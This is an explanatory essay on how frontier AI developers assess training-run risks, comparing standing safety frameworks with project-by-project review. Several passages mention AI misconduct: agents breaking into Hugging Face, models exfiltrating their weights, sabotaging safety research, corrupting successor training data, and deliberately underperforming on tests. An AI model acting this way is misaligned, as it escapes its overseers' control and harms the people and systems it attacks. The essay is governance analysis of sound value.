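# Assessing the risks of AI training runs: standing safety frameworks and project-by-project review

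## What is a training-run risk assessment, and what are the two ways to organise it?

A training-run risk assessment is a developer's judgement of what severe harm could follow from training an AI model, and whether its safeguards are strong enough for training to start or continue. A *training run* is one continuous effort to train or further train a model. A *safeguard* is any measure that lowers risk, such as access limits, monitoring, containment or protection of the model's files. The assessments that matter most concern *frontier models*, those at or near the highest level of general capability at the time. They cover the largest-scale harms: help with biological or chemical weapons, major cyberattacks, and AI systems that work against their operators. The company that trains the model normally does the assessment itself, with some help from outside testers.

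Developers can organise risk assessment in two ways. In a *project-by-project review*, the developer assesses the risks and makes a decision separately for each training run, model or release. A *standing safety framework* is a permanent written policy on how the developer identifies, measures, limits and reports severe risks across all its models. Comparing the two requires knowing when in a model's life the danger can arise, because an assessment made after that point is of little use.

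### The life of a frontier model

The first stage is planning, when no model exists yet. A thief could take little beyond the developer's research secrets, and the developer can still change any part of the plan or decide not to train. At this stage the developer can only forecast what the model will be able to do. Belfield (2025), in *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?*, lists what a company already knows before it starts: how much computing power the run will use, what the data contain, how capable the model should be, how the company will protect the data centre, and which teams will test the model and for how long. Some of this information can be used to check the rest. Compute and data roughly predict capability, through statistical regularities known as scaling laws, so a company that plans an enormous run but forecasts a modest model needs to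 explain the mismatch. A data set with many biological sequences is a warning that the model may have biological abilities. The forecasts can still be wrong, so Belfield wants developers to watch for surprises during the run.

Pretraining follows, in which the model learns general knowledge and skills from very large data sets. It produces a set of *weights*, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and anyone who copies them has the model. Theft is therefore a risk once the weights are worth stealing. The developer can still halt the run, tighten security or change the later training, but halting does not remove the risk of theft. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, points out that training is much harder to reverse than deployment, because a company can end misuse of a public service by switching it off, but a trained model on its servers stays worth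 stealing after training stops.

The next stage is *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and the training software adjusts it according to how its attempts score. The model now takes actions, such as writing and running code or using other tools, and it may do things outside its task. This is also when the developer knows least about the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches what the developer intends). OpenAI therefore relies most heavily on containment and monitoring during training, as it explains in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI also came to believe that frontier training should have no live internet access. At this stage, developers can still change the tasks, the scoring and the containment, or stop the run. They also save snapshots of the model during training,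 and tests on these can show a trend before the run ends.

*Internal deployment* is use of a model by the developer's own staff and systems, often before any public release, and it can begin before training finishes. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes two sources of danger. One is an employee or contractor who misuses or steals the model, perhaps in a "helpful-only" version without the public product's filters. The other is the model itself, which may have access to training code, security controls and its own safety tests. It could copy its weights out of the developer's systems, weaken safety research, or corrupt the data that will train its successor. The developer can revoke access or narrow the model's permissions at any time, but it cannot easily undo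 unnoticed sabotage that a later model has inherited.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) also includes publicly available models in its definition if the developer uses them for privileged work such as AI research, evaluation or maintaining training infrastructure. That seems right, since much of the danger comes from the model's access, whether or not customers can use the same model.

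Release gives outsiders access to the model, including some who are malicious. The developer can still filter requests, restrict the model to chosen customers or withdraw the service, but it cannot recall weights it has published. The developer usually publishes a *system card* at release, which describes the model's tests and safeguards.

### Danger before release

Many developers' policies, and much of the work of outside evaluators, have concentrated on tests just before release. METR argued in January 2025 that this is too late to prevent harms that arise before launch. A thief can steal the weights, staff can misuse the model in secret, and an agent can pursue goals that nobody gave it while it is still in training or internal use. Crash tests for cars and choking tests for toys come before sale because the main danger is to the buyer, and the same timing would suit AI if the harm came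 only from customers or mass adoption. METR compared AI developers with laboratories that study dangerous pathogens and with developers of nuclear technology, who have to take strong security measures long before anyone deploys the result.

METR concluded that developers should forecast a model's capabilities before training it and avoid building models that their safeguards cannot handle. At a minimum, it said, they should test for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use. METR still considered testing before release probably necessary, and it conceded that keeping a model secret gives some protection against theft. But it objected to developers and evaluators treating undeployed models as safe.

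How much this matters depends on how long models stay in internal use, and there is little public evidence about that. Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with advanced hacking abilities, was available inside the company from 24 February 2026 but was not announced until 7 April, so Delaney and colleagues put the internal period at six weeks or more. For OpenAI's GPT-4 they give roughly six months. They believe the period has since shortened, but their example is GPT-5, and the evidence there is only that METR had access for three weeks before the launch. OpenAI may have been using the model for longer. For most recent models, nobody outside the company knows how long the internal period lasted.

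Mythos Preview was also a trial of METR's remedy, because Anthropic tested the model at the stage METR had asked for. According to the model's system card, early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it held a 24-hour alignment review before giving staff wide access to an early version. The model passed. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, from the Institute for Security and Technology, reports that Anthropic later acknowledged that the most concerning behaviour emerged only afterwards, in monitored internal use. The review, which had trouble reproducing the long tasks on networked systems that had first worried the company, missed this behaviour, and monitoring caught it.

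One response is to lengthen the test. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes a legal minimum of ten calendar days, possibly rising to 90, in which a developer may use a new snapshot only for safety testing. The reasoning fits the Mythos case, since faults that appear only over long tasks or among many cooperating agents take time to show.

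Monitoring works only where the developer has switched it on. Gioino (2026) reports in *'We can't trust them completely'* that researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning think AI companies have often not deployed safeguards on the models they use internally. OpenAI now says it monitors all internal deployments in which a model uses tools, though this is the company's own account. Some outside checking during training has begun. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest RL run, under an agreement described in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

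### The two arrangements compared

If danger can arise from pretraining onwards, a developer has to assess a model several times, and the model changes between assessments. The developer can convene people to judge each case on its merits, or write rules in advance to cover every case. The table shows the pure form of each approach, though hardly any developer follows either exactly.

| | Project-by-project review | Standing safety framework |
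|---|---|---|
| Unit assessed | One training run, model or release | All the developer's models, or a broad class of them |
| What starts an assessment | A plan to begin, continue or release something | A trigger fixed beforehand |
| Who decides | People appointed for the project | Officers and committees with permanent roles |
| Standard | The reviewers' judgement of the case in hand | Thresholds and matching safeguards set before the results come in |
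| What the developer publishes | A document on one model, if anything | The policy itself and reports across models |

Anthropic's publications illustrate the difference in the unit of assessment. Each of its system cards deals with one new model. Its *Risk Reports* are public assessments of the risks of all its models in scope, published on a regular schedule rather than with each release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's standing framework, raises the possibility that a developer could offer a single analysis for a broad category of models, so that a new release would not necessarily need its own. This saves work as long as the new model belongs to the category.

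A *trigger* is an event or interval that requires the developer to repeat the risk assessment. It may be a date, a release or an increase in *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for improvements in algorithms, so that a run with better algorithms counts as larger even on the same hardware. Delaney and colleagues want developers to update the risk assessment within 14 days when a change undermines the previous one. They also want developers to report every three months even without such a change, because internal models change in many small steps that can add up to a large one.

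Under a standing framework, the decision-makers are in place before any particular model comes up for review. At Anthropic, a Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final determination of how a new model affects the latest Risk Report. At OpenAI, a Safety Advisory Group may review the company's conclusions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board may oversee them. A review set up for one project can have equally senior decision-makers, but someone has to choose them each time, and those chosen may be the people who most want the model finished.

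The two arrangements differ most in the standard they use to judge risk. A framework typically contains *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability that require specified safeguards once a model reaches them. One of Anthropic's thresholds covers models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use biological or chemical weapons. Reviewers then have to decide whether a model has crossed the threshold. If no threshold has been set, they must also decide how much danger is too much, when the model is already very expensive and nearly finished.

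Either arrangement can use a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a specified activity is acceptably safe in a specified setting. For internal use, Delaney and colleagues would base it on means, motive and opportunity, which cover whether the model or the insider is able to do the harm, is inclined to, and could get the chance to do it undetected. They expect arguments based on lack of means to fail first as models improve. They would also judge the result by *marginal risk*, the risk a model adds to that already posed by other available models. That choice can decide the outcome, because a dangerous model may add little risk if similar models are already available.

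### Where standing frameworks came from

The idea took its present form in 2023. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), written when the group was called ARC Evals, set out five components: limits on the capabilities a developer can handle safely, the protections it needs, evaluations to catch early warnings, a response that includes readiness to pause, and accountability for following the policy. The scheme already covered internal use. In METR's example, a developer that could not prevent its model from being used to help with bioweapons would have to refrain from deploying it even to its own staff. Anthropic published the first version of its policy on 19 September 2023. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, it said that perhaps the policy's most notable feature was the commitment to pause scaling or delay deployment whenever the company could not meet its own safety procedures.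 GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the policy's later overhaul, adds that the first version also contained procedural commitments, such as appointing the Responsible Scaling Officer.

Governments then spread the practice. At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. Their commitment to assess risks is weaker for training than for deployment. AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which the companies promised to assess risks before deploying a model and, "as appropriate, before and during training". This wording lets each company judge when an assessment of the training run itself is appropriate, and METR's objection applies to this stage.

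Even under a standing framework, someone has to decide whether a particular model has reached a threshold and whether its training run may continue. Anthropic notes that its risk assessment for Mythos Preview also informed decisions about whether and how to continue training. The two arrangements differ in how much the developer has settled before making such decisions. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had settled less in advance than the existence of a long written policy would suggest. It arranged the 24-hour review in response to what it saw in training, and it says its decision to withhold the model from general release did not follow from any requirement of the policy.

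OpenAI has proposed combining the two approaches through a standing rule that every frontier RL run gets its own review. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, it argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any such run, and it announced that it was working on a framework to codify the practice.

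## How does a standing framework decide whether one training run may go ahead?

Under a standing framework, the developer makes much of this decision before the run exists. It names the ways a model could cause severe harm and sets a capability threshold for each. For a particular run, it then forecasts what the model will be able to do, chooses when to test, and tests with a margin for error. It matches its safeguards to the result, decides whether the run may go ahead, and keeps a record.

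METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares the frameworks of twelve companies and lists nine elements: capability thresholds, security for model weights, safeguards at deployment, conditions for halting deployment, conditions for halting development, tests that draw out a model's full abilities, the timing of tests, accountability, and revision of the policy. All twelve frameworks include safeguards at deployment, but only eight set conditions for halting development, and only seven commit to drawing out a model's full abilities in tests. The nine elements do not include a forecast of what a planned run will produce, although METR had asked developers for one earlier that year. Most frameworks start from a model that already exists, so they are poorly suited to judging a planned one.

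### Threats and thresholds

Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI includes a danger only if it can trace a plausible path to the harm and measure the AI capability that would cause it. The harm must also be severe, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It must have been impossible to cause with the tools available in 2021, and it must be either immediate or impossible to remedy.

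Some dangers directly relevant to training did not meet these criteria. OpenAI put long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests and the undermining of safeguards in a separate group for further research, and set no High or Critical thresholds for them. OpenAI's example of long-range autonomy was a cyberattack carried out without human direction, similar to what its agents did to Hugging Face fifteen months later.

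Each danger on the main list has two thresholds. A model reaches *High* if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and *Critical* if it creates a new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, a model is High if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, and Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help. The thresholds affect a training run differently because they require safeguards at different stages. At High, OpenAI must secure the weights during development, but it needs safeguards against misuse only before outside release. For cyber abilities, it also needs safeguards against the model itself before large-scale internal use. At Critical, it needs safeguards during development, even if it never plans to release the model.

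Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now at version 3.1, sets *Critical Capability Levels* for weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. In April 2026 the company added *Tracked Capability Levels* in some of these areas. These are meant to identify models that could do "significant" but not "severe" harm, though Google DeepMind does not define the boundary between the two.

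Most thresholds are verbal descriptions, so reviewers have to judge whether test scores amount to, say, "meaningful" help for a novice. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association, concedes in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that this judgment is hard for cyberattacks. A developer can use numbers instead. According to METR, xAI's condition for deployment was a dishonesty rate below 50% on a benchmark called MASK. Such a rule leaves little room for argument about whether a model has passed, but a model that was dishonest in 49% of cases would pass.

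A few thresholds cannot help decide whether a training run may go ahead, because they describe effects that appear only after the model has been in use for some time. A model reaches Google DeepMind's first level for AI research when it "has been used to accelerate AI development" well beyond historical rates. One of OpenAI's two tests for Critical self-improvement is a generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) therefore examines the research record, and finds no significant end-to-end acceleration. OpenAI can apply its other test, for a superhuman research agent, to a newly trained model.

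### Forecasting what the run will reach

OpenAI gives forecasts a limited role. If it expects a model to pose a severe risk while still in development, it puts a snapshot from that stage through the framework's procedure. It also starts work on safeguards once a model looks likely to cross a threshold, before any formal finding. OpenAI calls for the same "extreme caution" with a model it forecasts will reach Critical as with one that already has. But it does not explain how it makes these forecasts or how confident it must be to act on them.

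Google DeepMind has moved in the opposite direction. In version 2.0 of its framework, from February 2025, it said it would assess the likelihood of dangerous capabilities before and during training "where appropriate". Version 3.1 omits that sentence and applies the process to "various checkpoints or versions of a model". A checkpoint exists only once training has begun.

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025), from the French nonprofit SaferAI, proposes that developers do most of their risk management before a training run starts. The developer states how much risk is tolerable and derives two kinds of measurement from that level. *Risk indicators* track how dangerous the model is, for instance by its score on hacking tasks. *Control indicators* track how well the safeguards work. The developer decides in advance what value a control indicator must reach if a risk indicator reaches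 a given value. In a hypothetical example, if the model solves 40% of a set of hard hacking tasks, monitoring must catch 99% of staged attacks.

The developer can model the threats, set the pairs and plan the safeguards before the final training run, when a delay is least disruptive. During the run, it mostly has to take measurements. The weak point is converting a tolerable level of risk into a figure such as 40%. This relies on expert estimates of how often an ability would lead to a catastrophe, and there is hardly any record to check them against.

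### Choosing when to test

A developer needs triggers for testing the model it is building, as well as forecasts. Early frameworks often used growth in effective compute as the trigger. In the first version of its framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which METR quotes, required a comprehensive assessment once a model was four times ahead of the last one assessed in effective compute, or after six months of accumulated improvements. The South Korean company Naver aimed to test every quarter, or sooner if performance rose sixfold, and it treated compute as one indicator of performance.

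The choice of multiple makes a large difference. Suppose a developer plans a run with 9 times the effective compute of the last model it assessed and will test the finished model in any case.

| Test at every | Checks during the run | Growth between the last check and the end | Most growth the rule can leave unchecked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubling | 2x, 4x, 8x | 1.125-fold | Just under 2-fold |
| Fourfold increase | 4x | 2.25-fold | Just under 4-fold |
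| Sixfold increase | 6x | 1.5-fold | Just under 6-fold |

A developer that tests at every doubling gets three checks, and the model grows very little after the last one. Testing at every fourfold increase gives only one check, and the model then grows another 2.25-fold untested. The sixfold rule leaves less untested growth than the fourfold rule here only because 9 is closer to 6 than to 4. The last column is a better guide, since a run can end at any point.

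Anthropic's baseline for each model was the last one that had gone through a comprehensive assessment, so small increases in compute added up. If each new model had 1.5 times the effective compute of the one before, the third would reach about 3.4 times the baseline and stay below the threshold, but the fourth would reach about 5.1 times and trigger the rule. If Anthropic had compared each model only with its immediate predecessor, none of these models would have met the compute trigger.

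### Why compute became a weaker trigger

All of this depends on compute predicting capability well. It does so fairly well for pretraining, but reinforcement learning (RL) can make a model much more capable with much less training. If the developer follows the 9x run with an RL stage that adds 10% more compute, the total rises to 9.9x, but the next check under both the doubling rule and the fourfold rule comes at 16x. The developer could therefore finish the whole RL stage without triggering a test, even if the model learned to break into computers during that stage.

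Effective compute is supposed to adjust for better methods, so in principle the developer could count the RL stage as a much bigger increase. But to know how much bigger, it would have to measure what the model can now do, and that measurement is the test the trigger was supposed to prompt. Anthropic had a similar problem with fine-tuning. It acknowledged in its policy that it had no metric for the effect of those improvements, so it counted them in calendar months.

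OpenAI wrote in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, "sometimes without major new training runs". This is plausible, although developers have an interest in dropping a trigger that forces them to stop and test. METR also points out that fine-tuning, better prompts and access to tools can substantially raise a model's abilities after its main training.

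Version 2 of OpenAI's framework has no compute multiple and applies to any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks existing safeguards do not already cover. This includes every frontier model meant for outside release, as well as internal agents that are a substantial advance. After a run of post-training, the stage that includes RL, Google DeepMind checks for a material change in capability using general benchmarks and sometimes quick versions of its danger tests. If the change could undermine its reasons for thinking the model acceptably safe, it does a full assessment before releasing the new version. Since 2026, Anthropic has relied on regular Risk Reports alongside its assessments of new models.

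Google DeepMind's trigger is based directly on capability, so it would catch an RL stage that uses little compute but greatly increases capability, which a compute rule would miss. But the check comes after the run is over, too late to prevent a theft or an escape halfway through. Microsoft's assessments cover more of the run. According to METR, the company assesses a model during pretraining, when pretraining ends and before deployment, then repeats the assessment at least every six months to catch later improvements.

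### Testing with a margin

Tests can miss abilities that a model has. Developers therefore try to draw out the most a model can do by testing versions that rarely refuse dangerous requests and giving them good tools and prompts. OpenAI still treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on what people may later get out of the model. A model may also underperform on purpose. If so, OpenAI plans to find test methods that overcome this, or to assume a conservative upper bound on the model's real ability. Google examines the same possibility in its assessment of Gemini 4 Argon's ability to help with biological and other weapons.

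The margin must also allow for growth between tests. Suppose the model in the 9x run would cross a dangerous threshold at 5x. If the developer tests at every doubling, the model is still below the threshold at 4x and well past it at 8x. A test that detects only whether the model has crossed the threshold would catch this too late, so the developer needs a warning that triggers before the model reaches it.

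The gap between checks determines how much earlier the alarm must go off. If the threshold lies at *T* and the developer tests each time compute grows by a factor of *k*, the alarm level has to be *T*/*k* or lower so that at least one check falls between the alarm level and the threshold. For the doubling rule, the alarm level is 5/2, or 2.5x, and the check at 4x sets it off. For the fourfold rule it is 1.25x, and the 4x check again sets off the alarm before the threshold. For the sixfold rule it is about 0.83x, which is below the last assessed model, so that model should have set off the alarm before the new run began. A developer that rarely tests has to set its alarm early, and it will then get more alarms from models that would never have reached the threshold. The calculation also assumes that the developer can predict test results from compute, an assumption that RL weakens.

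Google DeepMind has had a margin of this kind since its first framework, and calls the alarm an *alert threshold*. Version 3.1 places this threshold "marginally earlier" than the critical level, because a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. It gives no figure for the distance and sets no fixed interval between assessments, so an outsider cannot work out whether the margin is wide enough. The company says it may test more often, or move the alert threshold, if progress becomes too fast for the margin to be adequate.

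After an alert, Google DeepMind analyses the model more closely, with outside experts if needed, and draws up a response plan, which usually means applying safeguards. The alert does not stop development. If Google DeepMind judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, the plan may instead be to reset the alert threshold. This is reasonable if the first threshold was too cautious, but it also lets the developer reduce its own safety margin just after a model has used up part of it.

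Some models have reached alert thresholds. The Future of Life Institute's *Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) describes a model that crossed the alert threshold for one of the two critical cyber levels tested but reached neither level. Gemini 3.1 Pro later reached the cyber alert threshold too, according to ConductAtlas' *Cyber Alert Threshold Disclosure*, a third-party record of Google's model card.

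### Safeguards, the decision and the record

When a model reaches a threshold, the developer has to show that its safeguards are good enough. At OpenAI, staff put the test results into a Capabilities Report. They then write a Safeguards Report, which sets out how the harm could happen, which safeguard addresses each route, how well each safeguard works, and what risk remains. The Safety Advisory Group can then recommend deployment, ask for more evidence or call for stronger safeguards.

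OpenAI's framework requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk. A critique on the forum LessWrong, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, objects that OpenAI does not specify a level of assurance, and concludes that the framework "isn't much of a commitment". SaferAI's paired indicators would meet this objection by requiring the developer to say beforehand how well each safeguard must perform. OpenAI's approach leaves more room for judgement, which helps when a new model is dangerous in an unexpected way, but it also makes it easier to accept whatever safeguards are ready.

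Both companies also take other developers' models into account. OpenAI may lower its requirements if it can confirm that a rival has released an equally dangerous model without comparable safeguards. It must then announce the change, judge that the change does not meaningfully raise overall risk, and stay more protective than the rival. Google DeepMind treats the safeguards on comparable public models as one factor in judging the marginal risk of its own release.

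OpenAI's chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, makes the final decision. The company's leadership appoints the Safety Advisory Group's members and can decide without the group's participation, but the board can reverse the decision. Google DeepMind leaves the decision to "the appropriate governance function" without saying what that is. OpenAI documents the Safety Advisory Group's decisions and reasoning internally, and staff can ask for a summary, but the company promises public information only about major deployments. Under version 2, the public may therefore never learn of a decision to let a training run continue unless the model is later released.

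### What would make a developer stop

METR counts eight companies as having conditions for halting development, but those conditions differ considerably. Under version 2.2 of its policy, Anthropic would pause pretraining if the new model matched one that needed stronger security and that security was not yet in place. The Emirati company G42 would pause if it could not reach the required level of security. Magic, which builds coding models, would halt if a model scored above 50% on a programming benchmark before the company's tests for dangerous capabilities were ready. NVIDIA says only that it has mechanisms to pause development "when necessary". Amazon and xAI had conditions for halting deployment but none for halting development.

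Meta promises to stop development if a model would uniquely enable a catastrophic attack and the company cannot reduce the risk. But it first pauses to look for other barriers that would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds some, it adds the new scenarios to its framework and assesses the model again. This may well be right in a given case, since a model can help with one part of an attack without helping with the hardest part. However, Meta would be changing the test after seeing the result.

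Google DeepMind lists the conditions under which a model's risk is acceptable for "further development or deployment". It has no separate rule for halting, but the list implies that development should stop if the conditions are not met. Version 3.1 of the framework, however, specifies that deployment safeguards are not a condition for further development, which leaves security as the only requirement for continuing to train a model that has reached a critical level. Even then, the company can accept less security than it recommends if, for example, other models with similar capabilities have the same level of security. Security protects against theft, but it does little about the danger that a model acts against its operators during training.

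OpenAI has the plainest rule. When a model reaches Critical, the company must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. Version 2 of the framework, from April 2025, illustrated safeguards for High but not for Critical. OpenAI had no Critical models then and expected to update the framework before it had one. It was still rewriting the document on 18 August 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI designated Astra its first Critical model because of its cyber abilities. The company therefore had to work out what safeguards would be enough for Critical when it already had a model that needed them.

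## Why did Anthropic move from release-by-release reports to periodic ones?

Anthropic's policy once had a gap like OpenAI's, because the company had not worked out the safeguards it would need for the most dangerous models. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, when, by its own account, no model had yet reached that level. Anthropic dropped an implied promise to stop training if its safeguards were not ready, and began publishing Risk Reports that cover many models at once, every three to six months. The company had different reasons for the two changes, and a developer could accept one without the other.

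### Safety levels and the implied pause

Anthropic built the original policy around *AI Safety Levels* (ASLs), numbered sets of safeguards against misuse and theft that become stricter as models become more dangerous. When it released version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, hoping to define them later.

Anthropic still described its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), the last version before the rewrite, as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. A footnote weakened this promise. According to GovAI, the 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as reckless scaling by a clearly bad actor. The second version widened the exception to cases where any developer had passed, or was about to pass,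 one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

Reporting under the old policy was only partly tied to releases. Anthropic issued system cards, but it also tested on a regular schedule, at first every three months. In 2024 it finished one round three days late. Anthropic (2026) also admits on its page of policy updates that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and that tests in one area were not designed to establish the sixfold safety margin the policy called for. It then lengthened the interval to six months and replaced the margin with informal estimates. Anthropic explains in the changelog of its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) that the three-month schedule had led staff to test often when they could have been testing thoroughly or improving their methods.

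Anthropic issued nine versions of the policy between September 2023 and July 2026.

| Version | In force from | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | Set safety levels, with a pause if safeguards were not ready |
| 2.0 | 15 October 2024 | Separated capability thresholds from the safeguards they require; lengthened the testing interval |
| 2.1 | 31 March 2025 | Added a threshold for help to state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two |
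| 2.2 | 14 May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | 24 February 2026 | Dropped the pause commitment; introduced Risk Reports and the Frontier Safety Roadmap |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clarified the AI research threshold; stated that Anthropic may still pause when it sees fit |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | Let the Long-Term Benefit Trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers |
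| 3.3 | 26 May 2026 | Revised the threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons, and the rules for reports on single models |
| 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | Allowed Risk Reports to describe the position up to 30 days before publication |

Version 2.2 shows that Anthropic could also change its old commitments. In that version, it excluded insiders from its ASL-3 security standard, arguing that the few employees able to steal a model did not significantly change the risk. That may be correct, but Anthropic narrowed the standard in the same month that it first put ASL-3 into effect and had to meet it.

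### Why Anthropic changed the policy

Anthropic had hoped that its thresholds would make it clear when to warn governments and rivals of a new danger. In practice it often could not tell whether a model had crossed one. By early 2026 its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but these tests were too weak to show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were still ambiguous, partly because stronger models appear before such trials finish. The company added safeguards as a precaution, but its uncertainty left it with a weak case for asking others to act.

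The higher levels would also have been much harder to reach alone than ASL-3, which had proved manageable. Anthropic cited a report in which the research organisation RAND said that security strong enough to stop the most capable state attackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies. If Anthropic stopped training until it met such a standard, less careful developers could carry on and take the lead. Anthropic calls this a collective action problem, because the total danger depends on what all developers do. It concedes in the policy that no such situation has yet arisen.

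The old policy also discouraged candour. As GovAI explains, Anthropic had a reason not to find that a model had crossed a high threshold, because that finding could force it to adopt very expensive safeguards or even pause. Anthropic made such a judgement on 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, when it determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do all the work of an entry-level Anthropic researcher. Crossing that threshold would have obliged the company to show how it had reduced the risks from a misaligned model. Anthropic admitted that this ability was becoming hard to rule out with confidence, and that its assessment was more subjective than it would have liked.

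There is no evidence that cost influenced this finding, and Anthropic published a report on the model's potential for sabotage anyway. Still, a company can judge a close case more honestly when the answer does not put its next training run at risk.

These arguments explain why Anthropic dropped the pause, but it could have softened its commitments and still written a full risk assessment for every release. Its reasons for periodic reports were more practical. When it put ASL-3 into effect in May 2025, it wrote a report on its safeguards. This helped its staff understand the risks, so it decided to write such reports systematically. It also wanted Risk Reports to be more thorough than system cards and to stay applicable for several months. A report that isn't tied to a release can also cover models that are never released to the public.

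### What a Risk Report covers

Anthropic published its first Risk Report with version 3.0. Each report describes the company's models and practices as they stood on a *coverage date*, which must be within 30 days before publication. Anthropic allows this gap so that staff don't have to add very recent changes at short notice.

A report covers every model publicly available on the coverage date. It covers an internal model only if Anthropic has determined that the model could pose much higher risks from misalignment or automated research than models in an earlier Risk Report. Any internal model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research meets this condition automatically.

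This scope is narrower in some ways than the original one. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company promised to include internal models that posed significant risks beyond those of its public models, including risks from biological and chemical weapons. Under version 3.4, the company does not have to include an internal model just because it is unusually good at helping with such weapons. It also does not have to include a model that is more dangerous than any public model but about as dangerous as an internal model in an earlier report.

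For each model in scope, Anthropic must describe the threats, test results, safeguards and remaining risk, then give an overall assessment and explain whether the benefits justify the risk. It must acknowledge a significant risk even if rival models are just as dangerous. If it considers the industry's overall risk high, and defends going ahead partly because its own models add little to it, it must also describe its rivals' abilities and safeguards, the benefits of continuing, and its efforts to alert the public and encourage regulation.

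Anthropic expects to analyse similar models together, provided it justifies each grouping. The policy contains no criteria for similarity, and test scores alone would be a poor guide. Two nearly identical models could pose very different risks of sabotage if one only answered customers' questions and the other edited training code.

In each report, Anthropic must also discuss any safeguards that differed from its previous description, any safety goals it missed, and any decision to start using an in-scope model internally between reports. It must consider whether those decisions still look reasonable given what it has learned since. This would be useful for a model like Mythos Preview, whose most concerning behaviour appeared only after Anthropic had approved it for internal use.

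### When one model gets its own analysis

Periodic reporting can leave a new model out of any report for months. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 31 March with a coverage date of 1 March, then takes the full six months and publishes the next on 30 September. A model that enters internal use on 2 March would first appear in the September report, almost seven months later.

Anthropic's rules still require assessments of individual models in two cases. It must publish an analysis when it releases a model significantly more capable than any whose risks it has publicly analysed. It must also publish one within 30 days of determining that an internal model could pose risks from misalignment or automated research well above those of any model it has publicly analysed.

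In the example, if Anthropic made that determination on 10 March, it would have to publish the analysis by 9 April. But the 30 days start when Anthropic makes the determination, and the policy sets no deadline for making it. If Anthropic took until 1 June to decide, the analysis would not be due until 1 July, although staff would have been using the model for four months.

Anthropic also changed the baseline for comparison. Under version 3.0, it compared a new public model with those in the latest Risk Report. It now compares the model with any whose risks it has analysed in public, including in a system card. If Anthropic releases four models, each slightly better than the last and each with a risk analysis in its system card, none may be different enough to trigger a new analysis. Under the original rule, the improvements would have added up until the next Risk Report. This matters little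 if the system cards are thorough, and the next periodic report should cover the accumulated change.

### Who approves the report

Anthropic's specialists draft the Risk Report, ask colleagues for criticism, and usually consult trusted outsiders. Version 3.0 promised feedback from "separate internal reviewers", a condition that Anthropic has since dropped. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what it means for training and release. They must approve the report before sending it to the Board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the company's directors.

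When marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the Board and the Trust must explicitly approve the report. This extra check is sensible, since almost any developer can point to a rival whose models are as dangerous as its own. But the policy does not specify who judges whether marginal risk played a major role, and it requires outside review only in narrow circumstances or when the Trust asks for it.

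### What replaced the pause commitment

Anthropic now separates the safeguards it will adopt whatever its rivals do from those it recommends to the whole industry. It promises to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3, but security against theft by states is now only a recommendation. GovAI points out that Anthropic used to start from strict safeguards and could relax them if competitors fell short, whereas it now starts from weaker ones and will strengthen them if competitors do so or if it has a clear lead.

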